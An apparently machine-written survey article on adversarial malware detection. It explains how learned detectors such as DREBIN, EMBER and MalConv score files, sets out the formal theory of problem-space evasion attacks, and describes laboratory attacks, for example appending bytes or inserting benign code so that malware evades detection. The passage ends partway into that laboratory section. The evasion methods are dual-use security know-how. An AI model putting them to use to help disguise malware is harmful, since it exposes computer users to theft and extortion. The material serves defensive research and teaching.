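# Adversarial malware detection: how it differs from general adversarial machine learning

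## How learned malware detectors work and why malware is said to be a special case

Adversarial malware detection is the study of how attackers mislead malware detectors that use machine learning, and how defenders can make those detectors harder to mislead. Malware is software that steals data, extorts money or does other harm on the machines it reaches, and antivirus products try to stop it. Detectors that use machine learning share a weakness best known from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a photograph.

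Antivirus products long relied on signatures, which are rules that analysts write by hand to match a known family of malware. A signature is of little use against a file nobody has analysed yet, and there are many such files. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, cites the security company Kaspersky's count of 33.4 million unique malicious files in 2020, up from 21.6 million in 2018. Attackers can also disguise an old program by packing it, which means compressing or encrypting it so that it unpacks itself when run. To build a learned malware detector, the defender instead collects files already labelled malicious or benign, and a machine learning algorithm derives the rule from them, so analysts don't have to write it by hand.

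An attacker can target such a detector during or after training. An evasion attack changes a malicious file so that a trained detector labels it benign. A poisoning attack tampers with the defender's training files or labels. Both terms come from the general field of adversarial machine learning, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as the study of attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems". Li and colleagues say that the field's findings "cannot be automatically translated" to malware. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how a detector represents a file.

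### From a file to a verdict

A learning algorithm takes lists of numbers as input, so the defender needs a procedure that turns a file into one. This is the feature mapping, usually written φ. It leads from the problem space, the set of real objects that an attacker can alter (programs, say, or PDF files), to the feature space, the set of number vectors by which the detector represents them. A classification function g, which the algorithm learns from the labelled files, then turns the vector into a score. In a slightly simplified version of Li and colleagues' notation, the score of a file z is

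f(z) = g(φ(z)), and the verdict is "malicious" if f(z) ≥ τ.

Training determines g, but the defender chooses the threshold τ. Lowering τ raises both the detection rate (the share of malicious files that the detector flags) and the false positive rate (the share of benign files that it flags), so neither rate means much without the other. At a false positive rate of 1%, scanning a million benign files produces 10,000 false alarms. Studies of attacks also measure the evasion rate, the share of previously detected malicious files that the detector misses after the attacker alters them.

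### Three detectors

DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, is simple enough to follow by hand. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (*Drebin*, 2014) designed it to run on the phone itself. It extracts eight sets of text strings from an app. Four come from the manifest, the file in which every Android app declares the hardware and permissions it needs, its components, and the system events it listens for. The other four come from the program code and include network addresses and calls to functions that malware often uses. Their collection of apps yielded about 545,000 different strings. Each string has its own position in the feature vector, set to 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it does not.

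The classifier is a linear support vector machine. It learns a weight for every feature by finding the boundary that separates malicious from benign training apps with the widest margin. An app's score is the sum of the weights of the features it contains. For the FakeInstaller family, whose members send expensive text messages, the call `sendSMS` adds 1.12 to the score, the permission to send messages adds 0.84, and the declaration of telephony hardware adds 0.57. Arp and colleagues tested the method on 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps, repeatedly holding back a random third for testing, and it detected 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. They thought that rate acceptable because the average American smartphone had only 41 apps in 2012. The antivirus scanners they compared it with had false positive rates of 0.3% or below.

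Because the score is a sum, an attacker whose app needs `sendSMS` can still lower it by adding features with negative weights. Arp and colleagues themselves warned that "benign features" inside a malicious app may have this effect.

The usual reference point for Windows programs is EMBER, a public dataset with a fixed set of features. Windows programs use the portable executable (PE) format, in which headers specify how the operating system should load the file and sections hold the code, data and resources such as icons. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides features from 1.1 million PE files but not the files themselves, partly because copyright prevents the sharing of most benign software. Five groups of features require software that parses the file. These groups cover the headers, the sections, the imported functions, the exported functions, and general facts such as file size.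 Three more groups need no parsing: counts of each byte value, a histogram of how disordered the bytes are in different stretches of the file, and statistics on readable text.

The result is a vector of 2,351 numbers. Since a program can import any of a huge number of functions, a formula assigns each function name to one of 1,024 slots. Different names may share a slot, so nobody can recover the imports from the vector with certainty. This matters whenever an attacker has found a promising vector and needs a file that matches it.

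Anderson and Roth's classifier consists of 100 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features of the vector until it reaches one of 31 end points, each with its own value. The values from all the trees combine into a score. With the threshold at 0.871, the detector caught about 93% of the malware in the test set at a false positive rate below 0.1%. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection rises above 98%. These numbers somewhat overstate the detector's ability, because a file counted as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it, and as benign only if none had. Anderson and Roth call the dataset relatively "easy" for this reason.

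MalConv, the neural network presented in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017), takes a program's raw bytes, up to about two million of them, instead of hand-chosen features. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255, but Raff and colleagues did not feed these numbers in directly, as one does with pixel brightness, because that would imply that some byte values are "closer" to each other than others. Brightness 100 resembles brightness 101, but the same byte value may be part of an instruction, a letter of text or a piece of an icon, and the next value may mean something unrelated.

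The network first replaces each byte with a vector of eight numbers, learned during training. Next, 128 filters pass over the file in windows of 500 bytes, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response, wherever in the file it occurred. The final layers turn those 128 responses into a score. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) describes the score as a probability, with files scoring 0.5 or higher classified as malware.

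The detector keeps only the strongest response because it has to find a suspicious passage wherever it appears in the file. The contents of a PE file can be in almost any order, as long as the internal addresses still point to the right places. This also lets an attacker rearrange a file without changing what it does.

MalConv reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and on benign files) of 88.1% and 89.6% on test sets from two sources when trained on 400,000 files. Training on two million files raised these figures to 94.0% and 90.9%. Anderson and Roth later retrained MalConv on the programs used to build the EMBER dataset. At a false positive rate below 0.1%, it detected 92.2% of the malware, slightly less than their decision-tree model.

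All three systems are old, and researchers have since moved on to newer ones. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces the development of raw-byte detectors from MalConv to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) extends the EMBER features to 2,568 numbers and adds partial support for other formats, including Android apps and PDF files. But researchers still commonly run tests on the older detectors. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), for example, uses a classifier trained on EMBER data from 2018.

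Detectors suffer from concept drift, which means that the files they scan change over time and their training data goes out of date. Developers switch to new tools and libraries, and malware authors alter their programs to avoid detection. EMBER accounts for this by taking its test set from the last two months of 2017 and its training files from before then. The DREBIN experiment used a random split that mixed older and newer apps, so its 94% is weak evidence of how well the detector would have worked a year later.

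### Examining a file and running it

DREBIN, MalConv and the EMBER trees all rely on static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated environment and records what it does, such as which files it changes or which servers it contacts. Some features are available through either method. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) includes among these the program's calls to the operating system and the graph of which function calls which.

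Raff and colleagues stayed with static analysis, even though behaviour would seem to be better evidence, since an attacker can change a file's appearance more easily than its purpose. They give several reasons. Running every file in a virtual machine takes a lot of computing power. Some malware can detect that it is being observed and does nothing harmful until the observation ends. The test machine may also differ from the victim's, so that the harmful behaviour never appears. Static analysis takes little computing power and can stop a file before it runs, but it can miss code that only appears at run time, as in a packed program. Defenders cannot simply treat packing as a sign of malware, because many benign applications are packed too.

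### The adversarial example in image recognition

The standard against which people compare malware is the adversarial example for images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe it as an input with a small but deliberately worst-case change that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. For a picture x with correct label y,

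maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The norm ‖δ‖∞ measures the size of a change by the largest amount it alters any single pixel, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε.

To find a good δ, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a slight change to each pixel increases the model's error. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues shifts every pixel by exactly ε in that direction, in a single step. Mądry and colleagues repeat smaller steps and pull the result back inside the bound after each one. Tiny shifts are enough because their effects add up across many pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the score can move by εmn, and n is large for any ordinary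 picture. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong at ε = 0.25, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Both methods need the model's gradient, so they are white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the detector. A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the answers.

The attacker has to preserve the content of the picture, so a cat must still look like a cat. No formula captures that, so the bound on δ stands in for it. The justification is clearest for very small changes. Digital images often store each pixel with only 8 bits, which discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the range, and a change that small can hardly turn a cat into something else. For larger values of ε, the argument rests on human eyesight. Goodfellow and colleagues defend 0.25 because MNIST digits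 are nearly pure black and white and people still read them without difficulty. Mądry and colleagues likewise choose the permitted changes to capture "perceptual similarity between images", and leave better notions of similarity to future research. Even for images, the bound sometimes fails. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) points out that a picture can be near the original by such a measure and yet belong to another class or be unrecognisable.

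The best-known defence, adversarial training, comes from the same formula. The defender trains the model on attacked examples as well as ordinary ones, so it learns to give the right answer even after the worst permitted change. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, this cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues, using stronger attacks, kept accuracy above 89% on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs.

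Almost any grid of permitted pixel values is an image, so an attacker who finds pixel values that fool a classifier already has the adversarial image. Ling and colleagues observe that the same isn't true of programs, because an attack on the feature vector produces an "adversarial PE feature", which may not correspond to any working program.

### The claim that malware is different

Li and colleagues name three characteristics of malware detection that, by their account, other applications such as image or audio processing do not exhibit.

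One reason given for treating malware as a special case is that it lacks common, standard feature definitions. Image classifiers all start from pixels, but attackers and defenders can each represent a program as they please, and Li and colleagues think attackers can exploit this freedom. EMBER counts against the claim, since *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* describes it as widely used and as "a standard feature definition". But EMBER has had three versions with vectors of different lengths, it was made for Windows programs, and antivirus companies need not use it just because academics do. The more often attacks built for one set of features fail against detectors that use another, the stronger the claim.

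Features are also often discrete, and programs are highly structured. An app either requests a permission or does not, so that feature cannot be changed slightly. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) makes the same point about bytes, which it calls categorical data without a defined metric, so there is no natural distance for a bound like ε to limit. Decision trees add another difficulty, because their score changes in jumps and has no gradient to follow.

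The dependencies between malware features seem to me a stronger reason to call malware a special case than the discreteness of those features, because words are discrete too. In DREBIN, for example, an app that requests permission to send text messages automatically acquires the telephony hardware feature, so an attacker cannot add the permission without also adding the feature. The literature uses the term "side-effect features" for unwanted changes that the attacker must accept to keep the file valid. The claim can be tested by checking whether gradient methods from image recognition keep most of their success once their output is turned back into real files.

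The attacker must also preserve functionality, which means that the altered file still runs and still does its harm. Li and colleagues give the example of an Android app that fails with an error at run time because its manifest no longer lists a permission that the code uses. Ling and colleagues describe three ways an altered file can fail. It can violate the PE format, it can respect the format but crash because the attacker changed one byte of data that the program needed, or it can run but no longer do anything malicious. The changes that avoid these failures form the attacker's manipulation set, which plays the role that the bound ε plays for images. A later formal theory sets out its conditions.

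The requirement that two files have the same functionality is hard to check. Li and colleagues note that it is common to assume an "oracle" can tell whether they do. In practice, the oracle is a human analyst or an automated test environment. Ling and colleagues consider a theoretical proof almost impossible.

A malware author must keep the program working but need not keep the change small, because nobody looks at a program the way they look at a photograph. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that small changes are the wrong model for most security problems, and describes much of the research on defences against them as "toy games". It defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and treats malware that must keep its function as one case among several. Another case is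 a pirate who streams a boxing match and crops the video to escape automatic detection, which viewers accept as long as they can watch the fight. On this view, nearly every attack that someone would have a reason to carry out, including malware, differs from the textbook image problem.

Researchers can test how much the need to keep malware working hinders attackers by comparing evasion rates with and without that requirement. A steep fall in evasion when files must still work would show that the requirement is a real obstacle. Equal success using additions that don't affect how the program runs, such as unused bytes, would suggest that it hinders attackers little.

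Li and colleagues call a file adversarial if someone intentionally crafted it to evade detection or to help malicious files do so, and non-adversarial otherwise. An adversarial file can therefore be benign, such as a harmless program that an attacker plants in the training data. Outside their list of three, they also observe that adversarial and non-adversarial files coexist in the real world "with no self-identification", so a detector receives them in one stream and has to judge them by the same rule. In a laboratory, the researcher knows which files the attack produced.

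This may not set malware apart, since an adversarial photograph carries no label either. The definition is also hard to apply because it depends on intention. An attacker may pack a file to get past a detector, and a company may pack one to protect its code, but the bytes alone may not show which was intended. The observation matters most if collections of real files contain many adversarial ones that defenders cannot separate from the rest, and if defences against them cause errors on ordinary files. It matters much less if a simple filter can pick out the adversarial files.

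## Formal theory: what an attack on a program must satisfy

Early papers on evading malware detectors each mentioned some of the conditions that an altered file has to meet. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, collected these conditions into one definition and proved two theorems about when a change to a feature vector can become a change to a real file. *Tarallo* (2025), an attack on detectors that record a program's behaviour, builds on this framework, and Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) published an extended version of the 2019 paper under the same title. The definitions cover images and sound as well as malware, so they help show where malware differs from images.

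### The attack on a feature vector

Take a malicious file z with feature vector x = φ(z). The detector flags it because the score g(x) is at or above the threshold τ. A feature-space attack looks for the change δ that lowers the score most:

minimise g(x + δ) over all changes δ that satisfy Ω.

The attack succeeds if the score falls below τ. Ω is the set of feature-space constraints, which are meant to exclude changes that no real object could show. For an image, Ω contains the bound on the size of δ and the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 255. For a program, it usually gives each feature its own lower and upper limit. With a detector like DREBIN, the limits may let the attacker switch features from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0, because removing a call or a permission could break the app.

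Pierazzi and colleagues state the problem for any number of classes. They take the highest score of any other class, subtract the score of the class the attacker wants, and minimise the difference. With two classes, this amounts to lowering the malware score. An attacker who wants a safety margin can keep lowering the score until it is well below τ.

Apart from Ω, this is the formula that Mądry and colleagues use for images, with the sign reversed because the attacker lowers a score instead of raising a loss.

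### From the vector back to a file

The solution to this problem is a feature vector, but the attacker needs a file that has that vector. Finding such a file is the inverse feature-mapping problem. It is hard because φ is neither injective (different files can share a vector) nor surjective (some vectors belong to no file). In DREBIN, two apps that contain the same strings get the same vector, even if they use those strings differently, and no app has a vector with the permission to send text messages but without telephony hardware. *Tarallo* likewise notes that no valid program would produce many of the possible sequences of operating system calls.

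Gradient methods can work even when the feature mapping has no inverse. Pierazzi and colleagues also list the feature mapping for images as non-invertible, because they count the inner layers of the neural network as features, and nobody can recover the exact picture from those. But the layers are differentiable, so the attacker can use the chain rule to compute the gradient of the score back through the features to every pixel. This gradient shows directly how to change the picture.

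For a program, φ is typically a parser that checks whether a string is present or counts how often something occurs. A feature such as "contains this permission" has no derivative with respect to the app's code. The attacker can still use the gradient to find which features would lower the score, but not to find an edit to the file that produces them. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes the mapping as neither invertible nor differentiable, so the difficulty remains after seven years of work.

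Attackers can avoid inverting φ by editing the file first and then computing its features, which is easy. According to *REPLICANT*, the most established method for Android malware is to take self-contained pieces of code from benign apps, record which features each piece adds, and insert suitable pieces into the malware. Other attacks make random edits and keep those that lower the detector's score. A compromise, used in *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025), is to choose the features by gradient and then use an approximate inverse of φ to find a matching edit.

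### Four constraints

In Pierazzi and colleagues' framework, the attacker applies a sequence of transformations T to the object z. The result, T(z), must satisfy four kinds of constraint, collectively called Γ.

*Available transformations* are the edits that the attacker can make. An image attacker can set a pixel to any whole number from 0 to 255. An attacker who has only the compiled program may be able to add code but not safely remove any, while the program's author can change much more because they have the source code.

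*Preserved semantics* means that the object must keep its meaning or function. Pierazzi and colleagues express this through a set of automated tests, Υ, on which z and T(z) must give the same result.

*Plausibility* requires the object to look genuine to a person who inspects it. The tests for this, Π, are usually manual. In one attack on systems that identify programmers by their style, the researchers asked developers whether the altered source code looked as if a person had written it. For malware, that person is an analyst, and many files never reach one. Pierazzi and colleagues include in their comparison an attack on MalConv that does not account for plausibility.

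*Robustness to preprocessing* means that the attack still works after the defender processes the file ahead of detection, for example by compressing an image or stripping unused code from a program. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier Android attack because it only added entries to the app's manifest, so a defender could find and discard permissions that the code never uses.

The formal preprocessing constraint is stricter than an attacker needs. It requires that preprocessing leave the altered file unchanged. Many ordinary programs would fail this condition even without an attack, because they contain some unused code, which preprocessing would remove. A real attacker only needs the detector to still label the file benign after preprocessing.

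### The problem-space formula and its side effects

With these pieces, the attack on a real object becomes:

minimise g(φ(T(z))) = g(x + δ* + η) over all available sequences T, subject to

- z and T(z) giving the same result on every test in Υ,
- T(z) passing every plausibility test in Π,
- A(T(z)) = T(z) for every preprocessing step A in Λ.

Here δ* is the best change the feature-space attack found, and η is the side-effect vector, the difference between the features the attacker planned and those the finished file has. For example, to add a certain function call to a program, the attacker must also give the call valid parameters and import whatever it depends on, which may add features the attacker did not plan.

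Pierazzi and colleagues compare η to a projection in numerical optimisation. The point x + δ* lies outside the region of feature vectors that belong to working files, and η is the distance and direction the attacker has to move it to bring it back in. The image attack by Mądry and colleagues also uses a projection, which brings the picture back inside the bound after every step. That projection takes one line of arithmetic, but nobody can write down the region of working programs as a formula, so the attacker generally can't calculate η exactly in advance.

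Side effects do not follow any particular gradient direction, so they may raise or lower the score. If the feature-space attack had already reached the lowest score that Ω permits, side effects can only leave the score unchanged or raise it. If the attack stopped just below the threshold, they may lower the score further or raise it enough to undo the evasion.

### An example with invented numbers

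Suppose a linear detector like DREBIN flags every app that scores above 0, and a malicious app scores +3.0. One of the app's features contributes +2.0, and each benign feature the attacker can add contributes −1.6. Deleting the +2.0 feature and adding one benign feature would bring the score down to −0.6, but the malware does not work without the code behind the deleted feature. The attacker can therefore only add features, and two benign ones should be enough, since 3.0 − 3.2 = −0.2.

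Each of these features comes in a piece of code that also contains other features, which raise the score by 0.4. Each addition therefore lowers the score by only 1.2 overall.

| Benign features added | Planned score | Score of the real file | Verdict on the real file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.0 | +3.0 | malicious |
| 1 | +1.4 | +1.8 | malicious |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.6 | malicious |
| 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | benign |

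Two additions are enough for the feature-space attack, but side effects mean the real attack needs a third. The real attack would fail if each addition had side effects of +1.6 or more, no matter how many additions the attacker made. It would also fail if only two suitable pieces of code existed, because the app would stay at +0.6.

Pierazzi and colleagues note that the side effects of an insertion also depend on the object that receives it, here an app. DREBIN only records whether a feature is present, so if all three pieces bring in the same suspicious permission, its +0.4 counts once, and the final score is −1.4 instead of −0.6. If the app already had that permission, there would be no side effect, and two additions would be enough.

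### A necessary condition and a sufficient one

Pierazzi and colleagues first prove a necessary condition: a valid altered file can evade the detector only if the feature-space attack under Ω has a solution. They argue by contradiction. Suppose there is no solution, but some valid sequence T produces an evading file. Each step in T shifts the feature vector, side effects included, and the sum of these shifts takes x to the vector of the evading file. This total shift satisfies Ω, because Ω follows from the constraints on real objects and can be no stricter than they are. It also brings the score below τ, so it is a solution to the feature-space attack, which contradicts the assumption.

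An attacker can check this condition with little computation before modifying any file. The condition is even more attractive to a defender, because proving that no permitted feature change works would rule out evasion by any valid file. But a failed search doesn't prove this, because gradient descent can miss solutions.

The argument also needs a wide enough Ω. A researcher who limits the attacker to ten added features and finds no solution has learned little about a malware author who can add fifty. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) runs all its attacks on feature vectors and limits how far each feature may move, as image attacks do. Such a limit may exclude large changes that a real program could undergo, in which case a failed attack does not show that real files cannot evade the detector. It may also allow small changes that no real program could undergo,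 in which case a successful attack does not show that an evading file exists.

The sufficient condition is stronger. Evasion is possible if the feature-space attack has a solution δ* and the attacker can realise every permitted feature change exactly, meaning that for every δ that satisfies Ω there is a valid T with φ(T(z)) = x + δ. The proof assumes that the attacker knows, for each feature, a transformation that sets it to any value and leaves the others unchanged. The attacker applies these transformations one after another to the features in which δ* is not zero. The resulting file has the features x + δ*, with no side effects, so it evades the detector.

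Pierazzi and colleagues require the full set of edits, which is logically more than an attacker needs, since one file that realises one evading change would be enough. They require it because such a file might exist without the attacker knowing how to build it. An attacker who can change each feature separately can always build it.

Someone attacking an image has that ability, because each pixel can take any value regardless of its neighbours. In the invented example, the attacker cannot add a benign feature without its side effects, so the sufficient condition fails, but the third addition still succeeds. Most attacks on programs likewise meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. A feature-space solution exists, but the attacker can't realise it exactly, and only a search will show whether some other valid file evades detection.

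Pierazzi and colleagues add the corollary that an attacker who can exactly control only some of the features can restrict the search to those. For example, a Windows program never uses bytes appended to its end, so an attacker can set each one freely, much like a pixel in an image. The attack succeeds only if changing those bytes alone can move the detector's score below the threshold.

### The manipulation set and the oracle

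Li and colleagues define the attacker's options through the edits themselves. Write A(z, m) for the file that results when the attacker applies manipulation m to file z. Their manipulation set is, with the notation slightly adapted,

M = {m : z′ = A(z, m), z′ ≠ z, and O(z, z′) = true}.

O is the functionality oracle, which returns "true" exactly when both files have the same functionality. The resulting differences φ(z′) − φ(z) form a second set, the feature manipulation set, which is what Ω would ideally contain. M has no constraint for plausibility or preprocessing, so it is wider than the set of attacks Pierazzi and colleagues would call valid.

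Nobody can list all of M, so researchers work with an empirical list of edits instead. For Android apps, the list may consist of adding code and renaming classes; for Windows programs, adding code and renaming sections; and for PDF files, appending content that has no effect. Results obtained with such a list apply only to the kinds of edits on it, not to others an attacker might think of.

Li and colleagues also record how often papers assume that φ is invertible. Researchers tend to relax this assumption by ignoring dependencies between features, and then the file they build has different features from those they planned (x′ ≠ φ(φ⁻¹(x′))). This difference is the side-effect vector discussed earlier.

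Unlike the image bound, M itself does not require changes to be small. Li and colleagues list an assumption that some function measures how much manipulation separates two files, and one of their attack definitions minimises that amount. They concede that this assumption is often hard to validate, so papers may measure the distance between feature vectors instead.

### Why nobody can build the oracle

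No program can replace the oracle for every pair of files. Marastoni (2021), in *Program Similarity Analysis for Malware Classification and its Pitfalls*, traces this limit to Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can correctly answer any non-trivial question about what a program does for every program.

No algorithm can serve as an oracle that decides whether any two programs have the same functionality. Given a malicious program z and any other program P, we can build a program z′ that first runs P, hidden from the outside and without any effect on the system, and then does exactly what z does. If P eventually stops, z′ has the same functionality as z. If P runs forever, z′ never does any harm. An oracle that could compare z with z′ would therefore reveal whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Real computers have finite memory,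 which makes the question decidable in principle, but checking every possible state of a machine is infeasible in practice.

Recent papers nevertheless write the requirement as an equation. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026), for example, restricts the attacker to a discrete set of actions and requires Sem(x) = Sem(x_adv), meaning that the altered program must have the same semantics as the original. The equation is precise, but no general method can check whether it holds.

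Undecidability also obstructs defenders. The review *Intractable Problems in Malware Analysis and Practical Solutions* lists virus detection as undecidable, along with the detection of harmful behaviour that waits for a trigger. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, but some pairs are easy. If two files differ only in bytes that the program never reads, an analyst can be confident that they behave alike.

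This suggests that an attacker can do without an oracle by using only edits that are safe by construction. Pierazzi and colleagues do this in the Android attack that accompanies their theory, by inserting code that never runs. But a defender's preprocessing would try to remove such code, so the attacker has to make it hard to establish that the code never runs.

The other way is testing, which is why Pierazzi and colleagues define semantic equivalence relative to the test suite Υ. Two programs count as equivalent if they agree on every test in it. One failed test proves that the programs differ, but even if they pass every test, they may still differ on an untested input or on a date when the malware was due to act. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what the suite tests. In an attack on PDF detectors that Pierazzi and colleagues discuss, the researchers ran the altered files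 in a sandbox and checked that the malicious network activity was still there. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started each of their own apps on an emulator, which they call a "smoke test" because it cannot explore every path through the app.

Full equivalence is also a stricter requirement than a malware author needs. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) gives the example of ransomware that used to encrypt files directly and later does so by injecting code into another process. The new version executes differently, but the victim still loses the files. A strict equivalence test would reject it, although the attacker would be happy to use it. Υ can accept the new version if its tests measure only the harm, but then the theory depends on someone deciding what counts as the same harm.

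### An evading variant need not exist

Rullo uses a similar formalism to argue that attackers have no guarantee of success. Let V(z) be the set of all variants of the malware z that preserve its functionality, and let D be a detector that outputs 1 for malware and 0 for benign software. The variants that evade it are

E(z, D) = {z′ in V(z) : D(z′) = 0}.

The set E(z, D) can be empty. Rullo argues that because V(z) is discrete and tightly constrained, a detector may label every variant in it correctly, leaving no evading variant for any algorithm to find. Even if E(z, D) has members, no fixed number of search steps is enough for every malware file, detector and attack. An attacker who could go through V(z) one variant at a time would eventually reach an evading one if one existed, but could not know beforehand whether it existed or how long the search would take.

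Both claims are correct but weak. A detector that flags every file leaves E(z, D) empty, but nobody could use it. Discreteness is not the reason the set can be empty, because an image attacker also has nothing to find when the classifier is right about every picture within distance ε of the original. The argument is about the attacker's worst case, and it applies equally to every other domain. For malware there is even some reason to expect V(z) to be large, since *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) observes that an attacker can modify almost any static-analysis feature by bloating the program with useless content.

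Rullo's own experiment gives an idea of how often the search fails. Rullo tried eleven attacks on a version of MalConv, using five malicious files from each of 57 families. Ten of the attacks each found no evading variant for between 44% and 99% of the files. The other failed on 3.5%, and there were only about five files (1.7%) on which all eleven failed. No attack had more than 80 rounds of search, so even those five files may have undiscovered evading variants. However, Rullo did not run the altered files to check that they still worked, because the aim was to produce training data for a detector. Some of the apparent successes may therefore lie outside V(z). For MalConv, at least, E(z, D) seems to be empty too rarely to matter much in practice.

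### One scheme for pictures, sound and programs

To show how much their definitions cover, Pierazzi and colleagues described eleven attacks from different domains in the same terms. A selection:

| Object under attack | Differentiable feature mapping | How the attack keeps the meaning or function | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | yes | limit on the size of the change | none |
| Sound recording | yes | limit on the loudness of added noise | none |
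| Text | yes | similar characters, or words of similar meaning | none |
| Source code, to disguise its author | no | edits that are safe by construction | close to none |
| Malicious PDF file | no | sandbox test of network activity | close to none |
| Windows malware, with bytes appended | no | original code left alone | none |
| Android malware, with benign code added | no | added code never runs | some |

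The general formula reduces to the image attack under three conditions: gradients can be computed with respect to the object itself, the attacker can set every part of the object independently, and a simple bound on the change serves as the test for "still the same picture". There are then no side effects, and the problem-space formula becomes the feature-space one. This suggests that attacking a malware detector is the general problem with fewer simplifications.

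However, the fact that so many attacks fit one scheme supports this view only modestly. The scheme leaves the contents of all four constraints open, so it would be surprising if an attack did not fit. Whether two problems are alike in practice depends on what those constraints must contain and which search methods work under them.

Judged that way, the table still does not separate malware from everything else. Source code that hides its author is not malware, yet its feature mapping has no derivative, and undecidability applies to it as it does to all software. Appending bytes to Windows malware has no side effects, and neither does changing a photograph. The entries for text and raw bytes may also be more alike than they look. Pierazzi and colleagues list the text mapping as differentiable and MalConv's as not, but both kinds of system replace a discrete symbol with a learned vector, and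 neither replacement has a derivative with respect to the symbol.

Images also lack an exact test for preserved meaning. The bound ε is only a stand-in for one, as a test suite is for programs, but the two stand-ins differ in how much work they take to check and in how they can mislead. Checking the bound takes one subtraction per pixel, so an attack can do it thousands of times. Checking a program means running it, and if it fails, the failure may not show which edit caused it.

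### Whether small changes describe any attacker

Gilmer and colleagues question the image problem itself. They sort attackers by what they are free to submit. The most restricted must submit an altered input that nobody can distinguish from the original. Some may change an input visibly if they preserve its content, others may submit anything that does not look suspicious, and others may submit anything that carries a certain payload. The least restricted can submit anything, as when a thief holds objects up to the face-recognition camera of a stolen phone.

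Malware belongs with spam in the group that must deliver a payload. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system whose attackers would be bound by the rule for the most restricted group, and found no compelling example, although most research on defences seems to have that group in mind. The usual example in that research is a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it, but they point out that a vandal could knock the sign over instead.

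They also doubt that the usual bound captures what people can see. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but a large change by the standard measures. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, report that the value of these measures is disputed even for visual data, though attacks have converged on them anyway.

Neither a malware author nor a spammer who composes a new image from scratch to get an advertisement past a filter has much use for the perturbation bound ε. But the spammer can see at a glance whether the advertisement is readable, while the malware author has to run the program to find out whether it still works, and even then learns only about the cases that came up during the run.

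The criticism also applies to the formal theory of malware. Pierazzi and colleagues begin with a given malicious file and ask how to transform it. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would only modify a file drawn at random from the defender's data. A malware author can start from whichever program is easiest to disguise, or write a new one. In the notation above, this attacker can choose both z and T, so a proof that one particular z has no evading variant would give the defender little assurance.

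The theory therefore gives no reason to treat malware as a different kind of problem. Attacks are harder to carry over from images when the parts of an object depend on each other, because changes then have side effects and each altered object is hard to check. But this is true of software in general, and within malware the difficulty varies from one edit to the next. Transplanting working code into an app is subject to these dependencies, whereas filling unused bytes at the end of a file is much like changing pixels.

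## Laboratory attacks: what keeping the program working costs the attacker

Laboratory experiments can measure how well attackers do with each kind of edit. Researchers choose a detector, allow the attacker certain edits, and count the malicious files that get past. The results depend heavily on those choices and on which files the researchers leave out of the count.

### PDF files, with a sandbox as judge

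A PDF file is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts, and an attacker can hide harmful code among them. In 2016, Xu, Qi and Evans attacked PDFrate and Hidost, two detectors of malicious PDFs. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, both detectors rely on static features such as a file's metadata, its structure and the keywords of its objects.

The attacker could add elements to the tree or remove them, and needed no inside knowledge of the detector. The search used genetic programming, which starts with random edits, keeps the most promising variants and edits those further. The attacker used a sandbox, an isolated environment for opening dangerous files, to check whether a variant still produced the malicious network activity. An attacker who can run this check can try risky edits, including deletions, and discard the ones that break the file. Most later attacks only add material.

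The search also showed that the presence of font objects strongly influenced the verdict, although fonts are harmless. Pierazzi and colleagues note that an attacker can easily exploit such a feature, but a defender can remove it just as easily. This attack may therefore have succeeded partly because of a poor choice of features, which a defender could correct without making the detector robust in general.

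### Bytes that never run

Running every candidate in a sandbox takes time, and it is unnecessary if an edit cannot affect execution. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* describes a white-box attack on MalConv that appends up to 10,000 bytes to the end of a Windows program without changing the rest.

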